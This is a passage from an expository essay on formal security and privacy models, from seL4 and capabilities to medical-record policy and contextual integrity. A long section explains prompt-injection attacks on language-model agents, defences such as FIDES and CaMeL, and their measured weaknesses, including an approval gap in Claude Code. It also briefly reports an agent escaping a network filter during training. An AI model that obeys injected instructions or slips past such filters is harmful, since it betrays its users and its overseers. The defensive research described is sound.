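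Rushby's theorem also repairs part of Bell–LaPadula. On a machine that satisfies his assumptions, the simple-security and star rules are enough for noninterference, and nobody can swap the meanings of "observe" and "alter". But Bell and LaPadula also provided operations that change the access table, and two of those they proposed for Multics let information leak, as the Trojan horse described earlier did by opening and closing files. Rushby's theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that the access lists never change. For a system whose lists can change, he advises checking each operation that changes them directly against the unwinding conditions. Human gatekeepers can leak information in the same way. If an embassy has admitted a journalist every week for a year, she learns something when the guard turns her away.

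### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code in one small kernel, also called seL4, whereas the proof for Flume covered only a model. They assume that all programs running on the kernel are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows all the code.

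The kernel divides the machine into partitions that run in turn on a fixed timetable. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that a partition's contents depend only on its own earlier contents, the timetable, and the contents of partitions that the policy lets influence it, directly or through intermediaries. Partitions are allowed to know that others have run, since the timetable determines this. Refinement preserves the property because, like Roscoe's, it allows no unpredictable behaviour visible to programs. Murray and colleagues could therefore prove it for a simpler specification and carry it over to the code, using an earlier proof that the code implements the specification.

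The work uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs on seL4 use capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that entitle the holder to use an object. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. A partition that gave up its capability could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this leak by requiring whoever sets up the system to store a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, in a place no partition can reach. No partition can then delete the last copy, but the links between partitions have to stay fixed while the system runs.

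Programs also can't receive signals from devices, so they have to keep checking for new data. The proof assumes that devices don't write directly to memory, and that the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level code work correctly. Later proofs extended the guarantee to the compiled program on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. But Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that the verification still covers only a single processor core, and that it guarantees nothing if someone makes the hardware misbehave, for example with radiation.

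The record since then suggests that errors are most likely to be in the assumptions. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the proof of correctness in 2009, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code. Release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a crash that could occur on older Arm processors because the kernel didn't check whether a capability's memory was still in use before cache maintenance.

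Caches also create a leak that the proof leaves out. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A Trojan horse in one partition can fill the cache or leave it alone, and a spy in the next partition can tell which by timing its own reads. Each program touches only its own memory, so the kernel has no forbidden access to refuse. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the kernel can prevent this by giving each program a separate part of the cache, or by clearing the shared parts between turns and then waiting until a fixed time before the next program starts. Many processors lack the instructions this needs. Sison's group has helped develop a processor that has them, but a September talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) described the verification as ongoing. Even a finished proof could not be absolute because, according to seL4's *What the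 Proofs Assume*, proofs about information flow cover only the channels in the model.

### Guards in the physical world

Murray and colleagues assume that the computer is physically secure, and Anderson leaves locks, communication lines and the identification of users to other measures. So even a perfect monitor inside a computer relies on physical security outside it.

Nothing in the physical world checks every push, sound or photon before it reaches a person. Skin keeps out most microbes, but it lets heat through and a knife can cut it. The wall of a house is simple enough to inspect, but the neighbours may hear an argument through it. An immune system does much of its work on microbes that have already got in, and HIV infects the cells that coordinate the response. Police usually arrive after the burglary, and criminals sometimes bribe them. Each of these does some of a reference monitor's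 work, but none meets all of Anderson's requirements.

If a boundary were perfect, though, Critch's rules would fit Rushby's assumptions quite well. This is an inference, and the match is loose because Rushby's domains act one at a time. We can treat the agent as a domain that observes V, A and P and alters V and A, and the outside as a domain that observes A, P and E and alters P and E. Rushby's assumptions about new values and changes are then much like Critch's decision and situation rules. But the agent alters A, which the outside observes, and the outside alters P, which the agent observes. The overlap condition therefore requires the policy to let each influence the other, so noninterference forbids nothing. Perfect mediation would confine all influence to the proper channels, but those would still include the swindler's telephone call.

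Saltzer and Schroeder offer two principles from physical security for imperfect guards, though they think both fit computers badly. One is to compare the effort needed to break in with the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 four-letter passwords, which is a lot to type by hand, but a machine that tries a million a second can try them all in less than half a second. This comparison is easier to make for a wall or a safe than for software, where it is often impossible because the attacker is waiting for a mistake and nobody knows how long that will take.

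The other principle is to make sure that a break-in leaves a mark. A strong padlock on a flimsy cabinet won't keep a thief out, but the owner will see the damage. This helps if the owner can still respond, as when a general replaces a stolen battle plan. Guards that act after a break-in therefore tend to protect integrity better than confidentiality. An immune system can clear an infection and the police can return a stolen car, but nobody can make a burglar forget what he read. A breach of confidentiality can also go unnoticed, since looking through a window leaves no mark.

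### Worlds made of references

Another response is to build an environment where mediation is the default. *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* describes a proposal by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson to treat AI alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between people and AI systems, with object-capability programming as a precedent. In this style, an object can't read or tamper with another's contents. It can only send requests to objects for which it holds a reference, and the receiver's own code determines the response. A reference both names an object and grants permission to use it, and a request can include references to whatever the receiver needs for the job.

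Duettmann gives the example of sending a parcel. A customer who gives the delivery company a key to her house risks a burglary, but if she hands over the parcel instead, she risks only losing it. The clerk who takes the parcel can pass it to a driver, who gets no more authority than the clerk had.

Capabilities also prevent the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. Suppose a printing service is allowed to write to the firm's billing file, and a customer asks it to save a document under that file's name. If the service looks up the name and writes with its own authority, it will overwrite the bills. With capabilities, the customer has to supply a reference to the destination, and he has none for the billing file. Heiser counts resistance to this attack among seL4's advantages.

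The approach suits software best, because the designer can start each program with no references and add only those it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the same default because a mistake then tends to block a legitimate request, which somebody soon notices. A filter that lists forbidden routes fails silently when it misses one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past a network filter during training, a case of incomplete mediation.

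People live under the opposite default, since a stranger needs no reference to shout at someone or look at her. A burglar can also pick a lock, whereas a program can't forge a capability. Institutions can imitate capability security for some purposes. A bank can let a clerk approve a single payment without giving him access to the account, but only if the payment system offers no other way in. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses can pass everything through a sealed hatch, but few people would accept such conditions at home.

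Even in software, passing references on can conflict with secrecy. Duettmann values this practice because it lets specialists combine their knowledge, but seL4's confidentiality theorem holds only if partitions can't pass capabilities to one another. A designer can have flexible cooperation within a partition and proven secrecy between partitions, but this theorem doesn't provide both between the same two partitions.

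Duettmann writes that, in human terms, objects fulfil requests by consent. This is close to Critch's condition for opening a boundary, so a swindler can meet it too. Duettmann leaves open how to extend Critch's mathematics to protocols such as verbal consent. References also don't control what happens beyond the last object in the system. A program whose only reference is to a screen can still show a message to the person sitting there, who may have keys to the building.

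## Information-flow control around language-model agents

A language model is a program that continues text. A software agent built on one can also act, because the surrounding program gives the model a list of tools for tasks such as reading email or paying a bill, and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Researchers have applied the security models to these agents and measured the results.

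The main danger is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. Suppose Ann asks her agent to summarize her latest emails and send the summary to Ben. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward Ann's newest message to the stranger. If the agent does so, integrity fails first, because untrusted text has determined what the agent does. Confidentiality then fails too, because a tool call sends out a private message. Either failure can happen alone. If an injected instruction makes the agent delete Ann's calendar, nothing leaks. And even without an attacker, the agent can send Ben private information he shouldn't have.

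*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, traces the weakness to how models receive input. The model receives Ann's request and the stranger's email as a single stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates instructions from data. In Critch's terms, the email causes no infiltration because email is a permitted input, which puts the agent in much the same position as the pensioner on the phone to the swindler.

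### Defences inside the model

Many defences try to make the model better at ignoring such text, through training, warnings or a second model that screens the input. They do worse against testers who adapt their attacks to the defence. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which such testers got past a combination of two of these defences every time, and twelve others with similar ease.

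Defences against leaks that need no injection can also fail against new attacks. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a defence that relies on the model to notice when it needs someone's consent. The attacks the defence was built to withstand had extracted 1.9–3.0% of the private items, but new attacks extracted 43.8–75.6%.

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as a production model from four months earlier. But attackers can keep trying. If an attack works once in 100 attempts on average, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. At a sixth of that rate, the chance is still 15%.

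### FIDES, step by step

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in May 2025, labels the data instead of trying to improve the model. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. **Label each input.** Every item is trusted or untrusted, and has a list of permitted readers. Ann's request is trusted. Her emails are untrusted, and the permitted readers of each are its sender and recipients.
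2. **Join the labels.** The model's context is all the text it has received so far. One untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. As in Myers and Liskov's model, only people who may read every item may read anything derived from them all.
3. **Check each tool call before running it.** One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the context behind it is trusted. Another allows a tool to send out data only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

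These steps stop the stranger's attack, but if sending a message counts as consequential, they also stop Ann's agent from sending the summary to Ben, because the context became untrusted as soon as the agent read the emails.

FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. It stores the emails in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can have a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, summarize the contents. The summary goes into another variable, which the planner sends to Ben without reading it. The planner's context stays trusted, so the policy can require a trusted choice of recipient while allowing an untrusted message. The stranger might still get the quarantined model to write an empty summary, but he can't change who receives it.

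The planner can't carry out some requests without learning something from untrusted data. For example, if Ann wants a calendar entry made only when someone has proposed a meeting, the planner has to learn whether anyone has. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may then let the planner see it, because it carries at most one bit of untrusted influence. As with infiltration, though, the number of bits is a poor measure of possible harm, and ten yes-or-no answers can select one of 1,024 plans.

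### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't change that program. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, then checks each tool call against a policy written for that tool.

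The FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and can read the contents of a variable, but its context is then untrusted from that point on. CaMeL's planner can't read variables this way, so it is poorly suited to a request like "do everything on my to-do list", where the steps depend on what the list contains.

A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee that the data it uses is trustworthy. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent stores an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay the invoice. The plan is what the user wanted, but the account number on the invoice belongs to an attacker. Their system, SPA, also writes the whole plan first. It then applies the rules of Bell–LaPadula and Biba to every flow in the plan before any tool runs, and it keeps the labels on stored results from one request to the next.

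### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Most of these researchers use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Testers pair the tasks with attackers' goals and hide those goals in the data the agent reads. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

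| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (messaging) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, checks cut the ordinary agent's score from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Travel was the exception to this gain because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so hiding data only makes the work harder. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the travel tasks and increasing its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks from 8 to 16 percentage points.

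The result of zero successful attacks depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels covered every place an attack in the benchmark could come from. Nobody has a complete list of the places an attack could come from in a real inbox. Costa and colleagues also didn't measure the added time or computation, though they note that calls to the quarantined model increase both.

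In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The next table shows their results for GPT-5.2 alongside those for SPA, which Girrens and Wang ran on all four settings with the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. The two groups' percentages aren't comparable.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
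|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 1 in 240 runs |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 0 in 231 runs |
| Randori, checks on | 75.0% | 2 in 432 runs |
| SPA, checks off | 53.0% | 4 in 949 runs |
| SPA, checks on | 29.0% | 0 in 949 runs |

Randori's lead over CaMeL is uncertain because the comparison uses only 16 banking tasks, each run three times. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 56–94% for Randori and 11–64% for CaMeL with checks. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs also failed to finish.

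SPA's checks stopped only four attacks. With the checks off, the fixed plan, and perhaps the model's own resistance, defeated all the others. Turning the checks on lowered task completion by 24 percentage points, because they rejected about half of the runs' plans. Garby and colleagues estimate that in two-thirds of the banking pairings of task and attack, the attack would fail against any agent that plans first, since the plan would never include the action the attacker needs. Against these fixed attacks, the labels seem to add too little security to justify the loss in completed tasks. They might be more useful against attackers who adapt, which neither group tested.

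Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user told the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Information-flow control could prevent this only by blocking the agent from acting on any such file, which would also block the user's request.

### What the theorems cover

Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on the datastore of the particular steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that if two starting datastores d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

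Since g is fixed, the definition doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which steps the agent chose. Suppose Ann's agent reads her test result and books a cancer specialist through a public calendar only if the result is positive. The booking contains no data from the result, so explicit secrecy holds, but anyone who sees the calendar learns the result. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would, in effect, stop the agent from using any tool that might write public data after using one that might read secrets. The guarantee also assumes that the model is deterministic and doesn't cover leaks through timing.

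Garby and colleagues object that leaks through control flow can be efficient in agents, where data can easily become instructions. They propose instead the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. It labels every value, the conversation with the model, and the current point in the program. If a secret decides which branch runs, whatever the branch computes counts as secret.

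Their main theorem is a version of probabilistic noninterference that allows for programs that stop without a result, for instance because a check blocked them. If two starting points look the same to an observer, each still gives its own probabilities to the outcomes the observer could distinguish. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of no result. The theorem guarantees that there is a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, that is at least as large as both sets for every outcome.

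Suppose a program prints "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 when given one secret, and with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 when given another. The larger probability for each outcome is 0.5, and these add up to 1, so the program passes. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 with one secret and 0.3 and 0.7 with the other, the larger ones would add up to 1.4, and the program would fail. A program that always produces a result passes only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

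The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including agents that generate code and run it. Endorsing untrusted data weakens the integrity guarantee, but a second theorem shows that endorsement can't release secrets. The proof checker Lean has verified both theorems, and the interpreter that runs the agents is part of the same development. But LLMbda treats tools and data sources as part of the program, so someone still has to label real sources correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

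CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. When a secret makes a CaMeL program skip a step that would have changed a public variable, the variable stays labelled public even though its value now reveals the secret. CaMeL also retries failed plans using ordinary code that doesn't track labels, and each retry can reveal one more bit. LLMbda permits a one-bit leak when a program stops, but Randori's retries happen inside the tracked program.

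### Label creep and its remedies

Label creep in the model's context causes the drop from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks. Once the context contains one untrusted page, everything the model writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, as with a subject under Biba's low-water-mark policy. The labelling system can't be more selective without further evidence, because any word in the context might have influenced any word of the output.

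Hiding data in variables avoids this only when the planner can work without the data, and it makes planning harder. Even with checks off, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 65.0% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent. The planner sometimes confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, the gap across all tasks was only 6.3%.

Another approach is to try to identify which messages influenced the model's answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar answer, regenerates the answer from that set, and gives the new answer only those messages' labels. Other systems estimate influence from the model's internal attention weights or ask another model to judge it. These estimates can be wrong, and an attacker would have reason to cause such errors.

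Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES in February 2026, gives the planner the policies and lets it ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over all the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%.

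These figures assume that users judge every request correctly. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. Asking less often should help, but each endorsement then matters more, because a user who endorses an email also endorses any instruction hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

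Randori writes its endorsements into the plan before it reads any untrusted data. Removing them lowered its score with Qwen3.7-plus from 36 to 30 of 48 runs. Randori also debugs the plan first in a simulated environment where every response is trusted, so that untrusted data doesn't contaminate its retries. The simulation doesn't reveal information-flow errors, however, so a plan that works there can still fail on real data.

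SPA deals with label creep between requests by showing later planners only a description of each stored result. With checks enabled, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed. But the contents keep their original labels, so an agent that retrieves Monday's invoice on Tuesday still can't use its account number to make a payment.

### A boundary at the tools

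All these designs put the enforced boundary around the model, at the points where it receives data and calls tools. Shim and colleagues apply the same idea to confidentiality with FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the model identifies a privacy risk. Across their tests, it limited leaks to 0–3.3% of private items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. It still uses a language model to compare outgoing text with the protected records, but that model doesn't receive the outsider's conversation.

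A boundary of this kind needs complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, a programming agent that asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers. It did not ask before running a simple network test, which an injected instruction could use to send out secret keys.

Inside the model, nothing has a separate label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating the influence of different sources within a model as an unsolved research problem. The labels can therefore show what might have influenced an action, but not what did. This fits the earlier result that fixed labels can't give extra protection to a part of an agent that both perceives and acts. FIDES and CaMeL get round that limit by dividing the agent into a model that reads untrusted text but can't act and a model that acts but doesn't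 read it. (The comparison is an inference, not a claim in either paper.)

The division doesn't protect Ann from the planner. FIDES assumes the planner is trustworthy, so if the planner misunderstands her request and pays the wrong person, every label can be correct and the policy will still allow the payment. The position paper recommends treating the model as untrusted, so that the policy limits what it can do whatever causes its mistakes. But the policy would then have to specify which payments Ann wants, and she has probably told only the agent.

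## Stating a policy for people and institutions

Goguen and Meseguer proposed four stages for making a system secure: finding out what the community using it needs, stating those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. Finding out what Ann wants from her agent is part of the first stage. Goguen and Meseguer complained that most security researchers ignored the social setting, and held that the users themselves must be satisfied that the system is secure enough for their purposes. *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on their paper, suggests that the second and third stages might swap places or repeat, because a formal requirement refers to things in the model.

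The formal tools help with the last three stages. A community can use labels and noninterference to state its requirements, state machines to describe the system, and unwinding to prove that the system meets the requirements. The tools don't help with the first stage. Noninterference defines exactly what it would mean for visitors not to learn the salaries, but no theorem shows that a firm that publishes everyone's pay should adopt that requirement.

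Even the later stages depend on things that programs usually supply and people don't.

| What the models need | The payroll program | A person or an institution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of states | The values its variables can take | People learn and age, and institutions hire and reorganize |
| Declared inputs and outputs | Its commands and its screen | Gossip, blushes and lit windows also carry information |
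| Known domains | The accounts on the computer | A doctor may also be a patient, a manager and a neighbour |
| An authority that assigns labels | The firm | A patient, her family, her doctors and the state may all claim the right |

According to the Purdue lecture, Goguen and Meseguer's model also assumes that the system holds nothing sensitive at the start. This assumption fails for a new employee who remembers her last employer's confidential plans.

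### A consultant between two banks

Financial firms have long had to deal with what their staff remember about clients. An analyst who has seen one client's private plans may not advise that client's competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turns this rule into a mathematical model. The UK Stock Exchange's version of the rule already had the force of law.

In the model, all the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. The system records every file that each person opens. She may open a file r only if, for every file c that she has opened before,

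class(c) ≠ class(r) or company(c) = company(r).

Suppose a consultancy holds files on two rival banks, North and South, and on an oil company. A new consultant makes four requests in this order:

| She asks for | She has already opened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North's accounts | Nothing | Allowed |
| The oil company's accounts | North | Allowed, because the oil company is in another class |
| North's list of loans | North, oil company | Allowed, because she already knows about North |
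| South's accounts | North, oil company | Refused |

If she had started with South, the system would now refuse her access to North's files. She was free to choose either side, but she can't switch after choosing.

Goguen and Meseguer had already allowed for policies that depend on history, by attaching a condition about past actions to a noninterference requirement. The wall could be written the same way, though this is an inference. If the consultant has already opened North's files, her command to open South's would have to have no effect on what anyone sees.

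Brewer and Nash argue that Bell–LaPadula can't represent the policy. Suppose the colleague who handles South falls ill and a manager wants the consultant to take over. The manager needs to know what she has already read, but her Bell–LaPadula label only shows what she may read. Labels can express either her free choice at the start or the restriction that follows it, but not both. Other researchers have disputed this claim, and *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports that Brewer and Nash's original proof has a major flaw, citing Lin's 1989 work. Their conflict classes also don't suit every company. A bank that sells insurance competes with insurers that don't compete with other banks, so it doesn't fit into a single class.

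A second rule covers writing. If our consultant copied North's plans into the oil company's file, a colleague who works for South and the oil company could read them there. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let a person write to a company's files only if she has opened no other company's confidential files. The consultant has opened the files of both North and the oil company, so she can't write to either company's files. She can advise both clients, but she can't record her advice on the system, which is a milder version of what happened to the sealed agent.

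The model makes an exception for data disguised so that readers can't tell which company it describes. Brewer and Nash assume that effective disguise is possible, but acknowledge that it requires enough data to prevent readers from inferring the source. Data from two banks is not enough, because a consultant who knows North's profit can work out South's from their average, just as two of the employees could work out the third's salary.

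The wall suits people better than Bell–LaPadula's changeable levels, because it doesn't depend on anyone forgetting. But it treats a person as knowing only what the system has recorded her opening, so it doesn't account for what a consultant learned by working at South last year or hearing its plans over dinner.

### Why levels failed for medical records

In 1995 the British government wanted to put all medical records in one system. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body, asked the computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who described the reference monitor) to write a security policy. He describes this in *Boundaries*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*.

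The Department of Health proposed classifying records of sexually transmitted diseases as Secret, ordinary patient records as Confidential, and administrative data such as prescriptions as Restricted. The scheme fails for a prescription for HIV drugs, which should be Restricted because it is a prescription but Secret because it reveals that the patient has HIV.

Patients differ in what they want to hide, so a better ranking of diseases would not have solved the problem. In *Security in Clinical Information Systems*, Ross Anderson (1996) gives the examples of an AIDS campaigner who makes his HIV status public and a Jehovah's Witness who is deeply ashamed of a blood transfusion. He concludes that the patient should decide how sensitive a record is.

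An attempt to write rules for a single lifelong record also failed, after growing to more than 60 rules. A birth record, for instance, is also part of the mother's record. The BMA policy instead defines a record as the largest set of facts that the same people may see, so one patient can have several. Each record carries a list of the people who may read it and add to it. Information from record A may go into record B only if

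readers(B) ⊆ readers(A).

Suppose Ann, her doctor and the practice nurse may read her general record, but only Ann and her doctor may read the record of her depression. The doctor may copy a blood pressure reading from the general record into the depression record, but may not copy anything the other way. This is an ordinary information-flow rule, and a computer can enforce it.

Only the clinician responsible for a record may change its access list, and she may add only other health professionals. She must tell the patient about every addition and get his consent, except in emergencies or where the law provides otherwise. The patient's consent serves as declassification. Ross Anderson rejected the usual alternative, a "need to know", because administrators, insurers and the police can all claim one. In his account, the patient's right to privacy outweighs even a surgeon's wish to know whether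 he has HIV so that she can take extra care with needles.

The policy also limits how many records one person can reach. Goguen and Meseguer had explicitly excluded the danger of people inferring secrets by combining information they are allowed to have. Ross Anderson was not much concerned about one receptionist who could see 2,000 patients' records, but was very concerned about 32,000 receptionists who could each see 56 million. So a patient must get a special warning before anyone who already has access to many people's records is added to the list of those who can see his.

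Some questions stayed open. The policy uses "patient" to include a parent or other representative, but leaves the rules for unconscious or mentally incapacitated patients to others. Doctors disagreed about whether an ordinary record should show that a hidden one exists. In the Netherlands, doctors removed patients' records from their computers after a cancer diagnosis, and insurers learned to treat a blank record as a sign of cancer. But if nothing marks the gap, a doctor may not know to ask about something that affects treatment.

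Hospitals then found it hard to say who belonged on the lists. A system in Hastings let a ward nurse see the records of anyone who had been on her ward in the previous 90 days. This rule required data on which nurses and patients were on which wards, and the administrative system that held the data was unreliable and often down. A later national programme based access on a person's job and relationship to the patient. Receptionists got access to the records because they needed to change appointment times, and some could then read psychiatric patients' case notes, which the psychiatrist had kept in a filing cabinet when they were on paper.

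Ross Anderson's *An Update on the BMA Security Policy* concludes that available technology could solve many of the problems fairly easily, and that the remaining hard problems were "unavoidably political".

### The norms of a setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a more general way to describe what patients expect. It judges a flow of personal information by the norms of the setting where it occurs. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, quotes a summary of its variables: the context, the capacities in which people send and receive the information, the type of information, and the "principle of transmission", the condition under which it passes. The person whom the information is about matters too. Ann's doctor follows the norms of medicine if he tells a specialist about her depression in order to treat it, but breaks them if he tells her employer.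 A secrecy level attached to the diagnosis would have to allow for both cases.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed some of this theory in temporal logic. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a set of slides on the work, uses a clause from the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy. A bank that shares customers' private information with an unaffiliated company must notify them, either before or afterwards. The bank is the sender, the other company the recipient and the customer the subject, and the duty to notify is the principle of transmission. In simplified form, the rule is

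G(share → (O notify ∨ F notify)),

where G means "at every moment", O means "now or earlier" and F means "now or later".

An auditor can check rules like this against a single log, whereas noninterference requires comparing two runs of the system, which isn't possible for a hospital. But an auditor can't find a breach of this particular rule in a log, because the bank might still send the notice later. That would change if the law set a deadline of 30 days. The method also covers only logged messages, so it would miss what Ann's employer infers from her Tuesday absences.

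Barth and colleagues applied their approach to sample clauses from several US privacy laws. Later researchers encoded the entire Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health information, along with the financial privacy law. They needed a logic that could express deadlines, the purposes of a disclosure, and clauses that refer to the law itself.

A computer can only partly check whether someone has followed a rule about purpose. According to *Boundaries*, the Privacy Rule lets hospitals disclose information to support treatment or payment but requires the patient's consent for other disclosures. A formula can require that the purpose be treatment, and the log can show that a doctor entered "treatment" as the reason, but a person has to judge whether he was treating the patient or looking up someone he was dating.

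According to the slides, the formal work covers the descriptive part of contextual integrity, so it can be used to state what a setting's norms are but not whether they are good, a question central to Nissenbaum's theory. Nissenbaum (2007) presents the theory as a normative framework for evaluating information flows, and complains that when philosophical theories give no guidance on real conflicts, interested parties fight over the policy instead.

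Some researchers have tried to automate part of the first stage. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, translate users' expectations into rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. A hospital could use this to learn what most people expect, but the AIDS campaigner and the Jehovah's Witness would still need rules of their own. Expectations also change. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a project description, gives the example of a classroom discussion board whose privacy norms shift when teaching moves to large online courses, and proposes formal models of these changes. A school could use such a model to notice that its policy is out of date, but it would still have to decide whether to follow the new norm or resist it.

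### Detecting a breach by prediction

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, has proposed a test for breaches that doesn't start from a list of norms. He is the defender of boundaries who answered the question about food sources. In his view, a boundary divides a causal model (a diagram of variables with arrows showing which affect which) rather than a region of physical space. The model leaves out most physical detail. For a person, it might have an arrow from what she hears to what she thinks, but none from air pressure to the tissue of her ear.

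The test compares two models with the same variables. The ordinary model has only arrows that respect the boundary. The augmented model is the best predictor among models that may also have arrows crossing the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the ordinary model predict worse, relative to the augmented one, than it would have without the action.

Suppose both models give a 90% chance that a woman will answer when someone speaks to her. She answers, and the models do equally well. Then an explosion deafens her, and she doesn't answer the next question. The ordinary model gave a 10% chance that she wouldn't answer, but the augmented model, which includes the damage to her ear, gave a 99% chance. If we measure a model's error by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the ordinary model's error is about 3.3 bits larger.

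This is close to Critch's infiltration. If the ordinary model is the best one that respects the boundary, its average extra error in predicting the next V and A equals the infiltration. (This is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.) But davidad's ordinary model describes typical conditions, so it can also fail when something extreme arrives through the senses, a failure that infiltration does not include.

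He therefore sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. An influence pierces a boundary if it takes a path outside the usual flow through the senses, one that the abstract model leaves out. Ordinary speech doesn't do this, but a sound does if it damages the hearer or goes beyond the range of conditions the model covers.

This gives a sensible answer for the explosion, but a worse one for a neighbour who plays loud music every night. The music reaches the woman through her ears, and a model of typical people predicts quite well that she will sleep badly and become irritable. The music therefore may not pierce her boundary, however miserable she is. A town could set a decibel limit, but it would first have to decide how much noise residents should have to put up with, which is again a question for the first stage.

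Persuasion is harder still. For davidad, exploiting someone's existing tendencies is not a violation if nobody has corrupted them, so the swindler again commits no violation. An unprecedented stimulus that overwhelmed the victim's judgment would be a violation. But because the standard is what is typical, a trick may stop being a violation once it is common enough for the model to predict its victims' behaviour. He accepts that psychological harm needs extra criteria. His suggestions include forbidding superhuman AI systems that act on their own from communicating with people at all, and using a separate definition of deception, which would require modelling what people believe.

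The choice of baseline is also a problem when the harm is physical. According to davidad, walling someone in with concrete would probably pierce her boundary, because the model predicts that people can walk to the next street. If she is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete adds no error to the model's predictions. One commenter asked how the test could distinguish a virus from a nutrient without referring to preferences, since cells let in both. A model of a healthy cell would make wrong predictions after the virus entered and not after the nutrient did, but someone has to specify that the model should describe healthy cells.

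### Crossings that are clearly wrong

A community can still forbid the boundary crossings it is sure about. Goguen and Meseguer define a policy as a set of noninterference requirements, and a system satisfies the policy if it meets each one. A hospital whose staff agree on three requirements and disagree about twenty others can state and verify the three while the staff continue to debate the rest.

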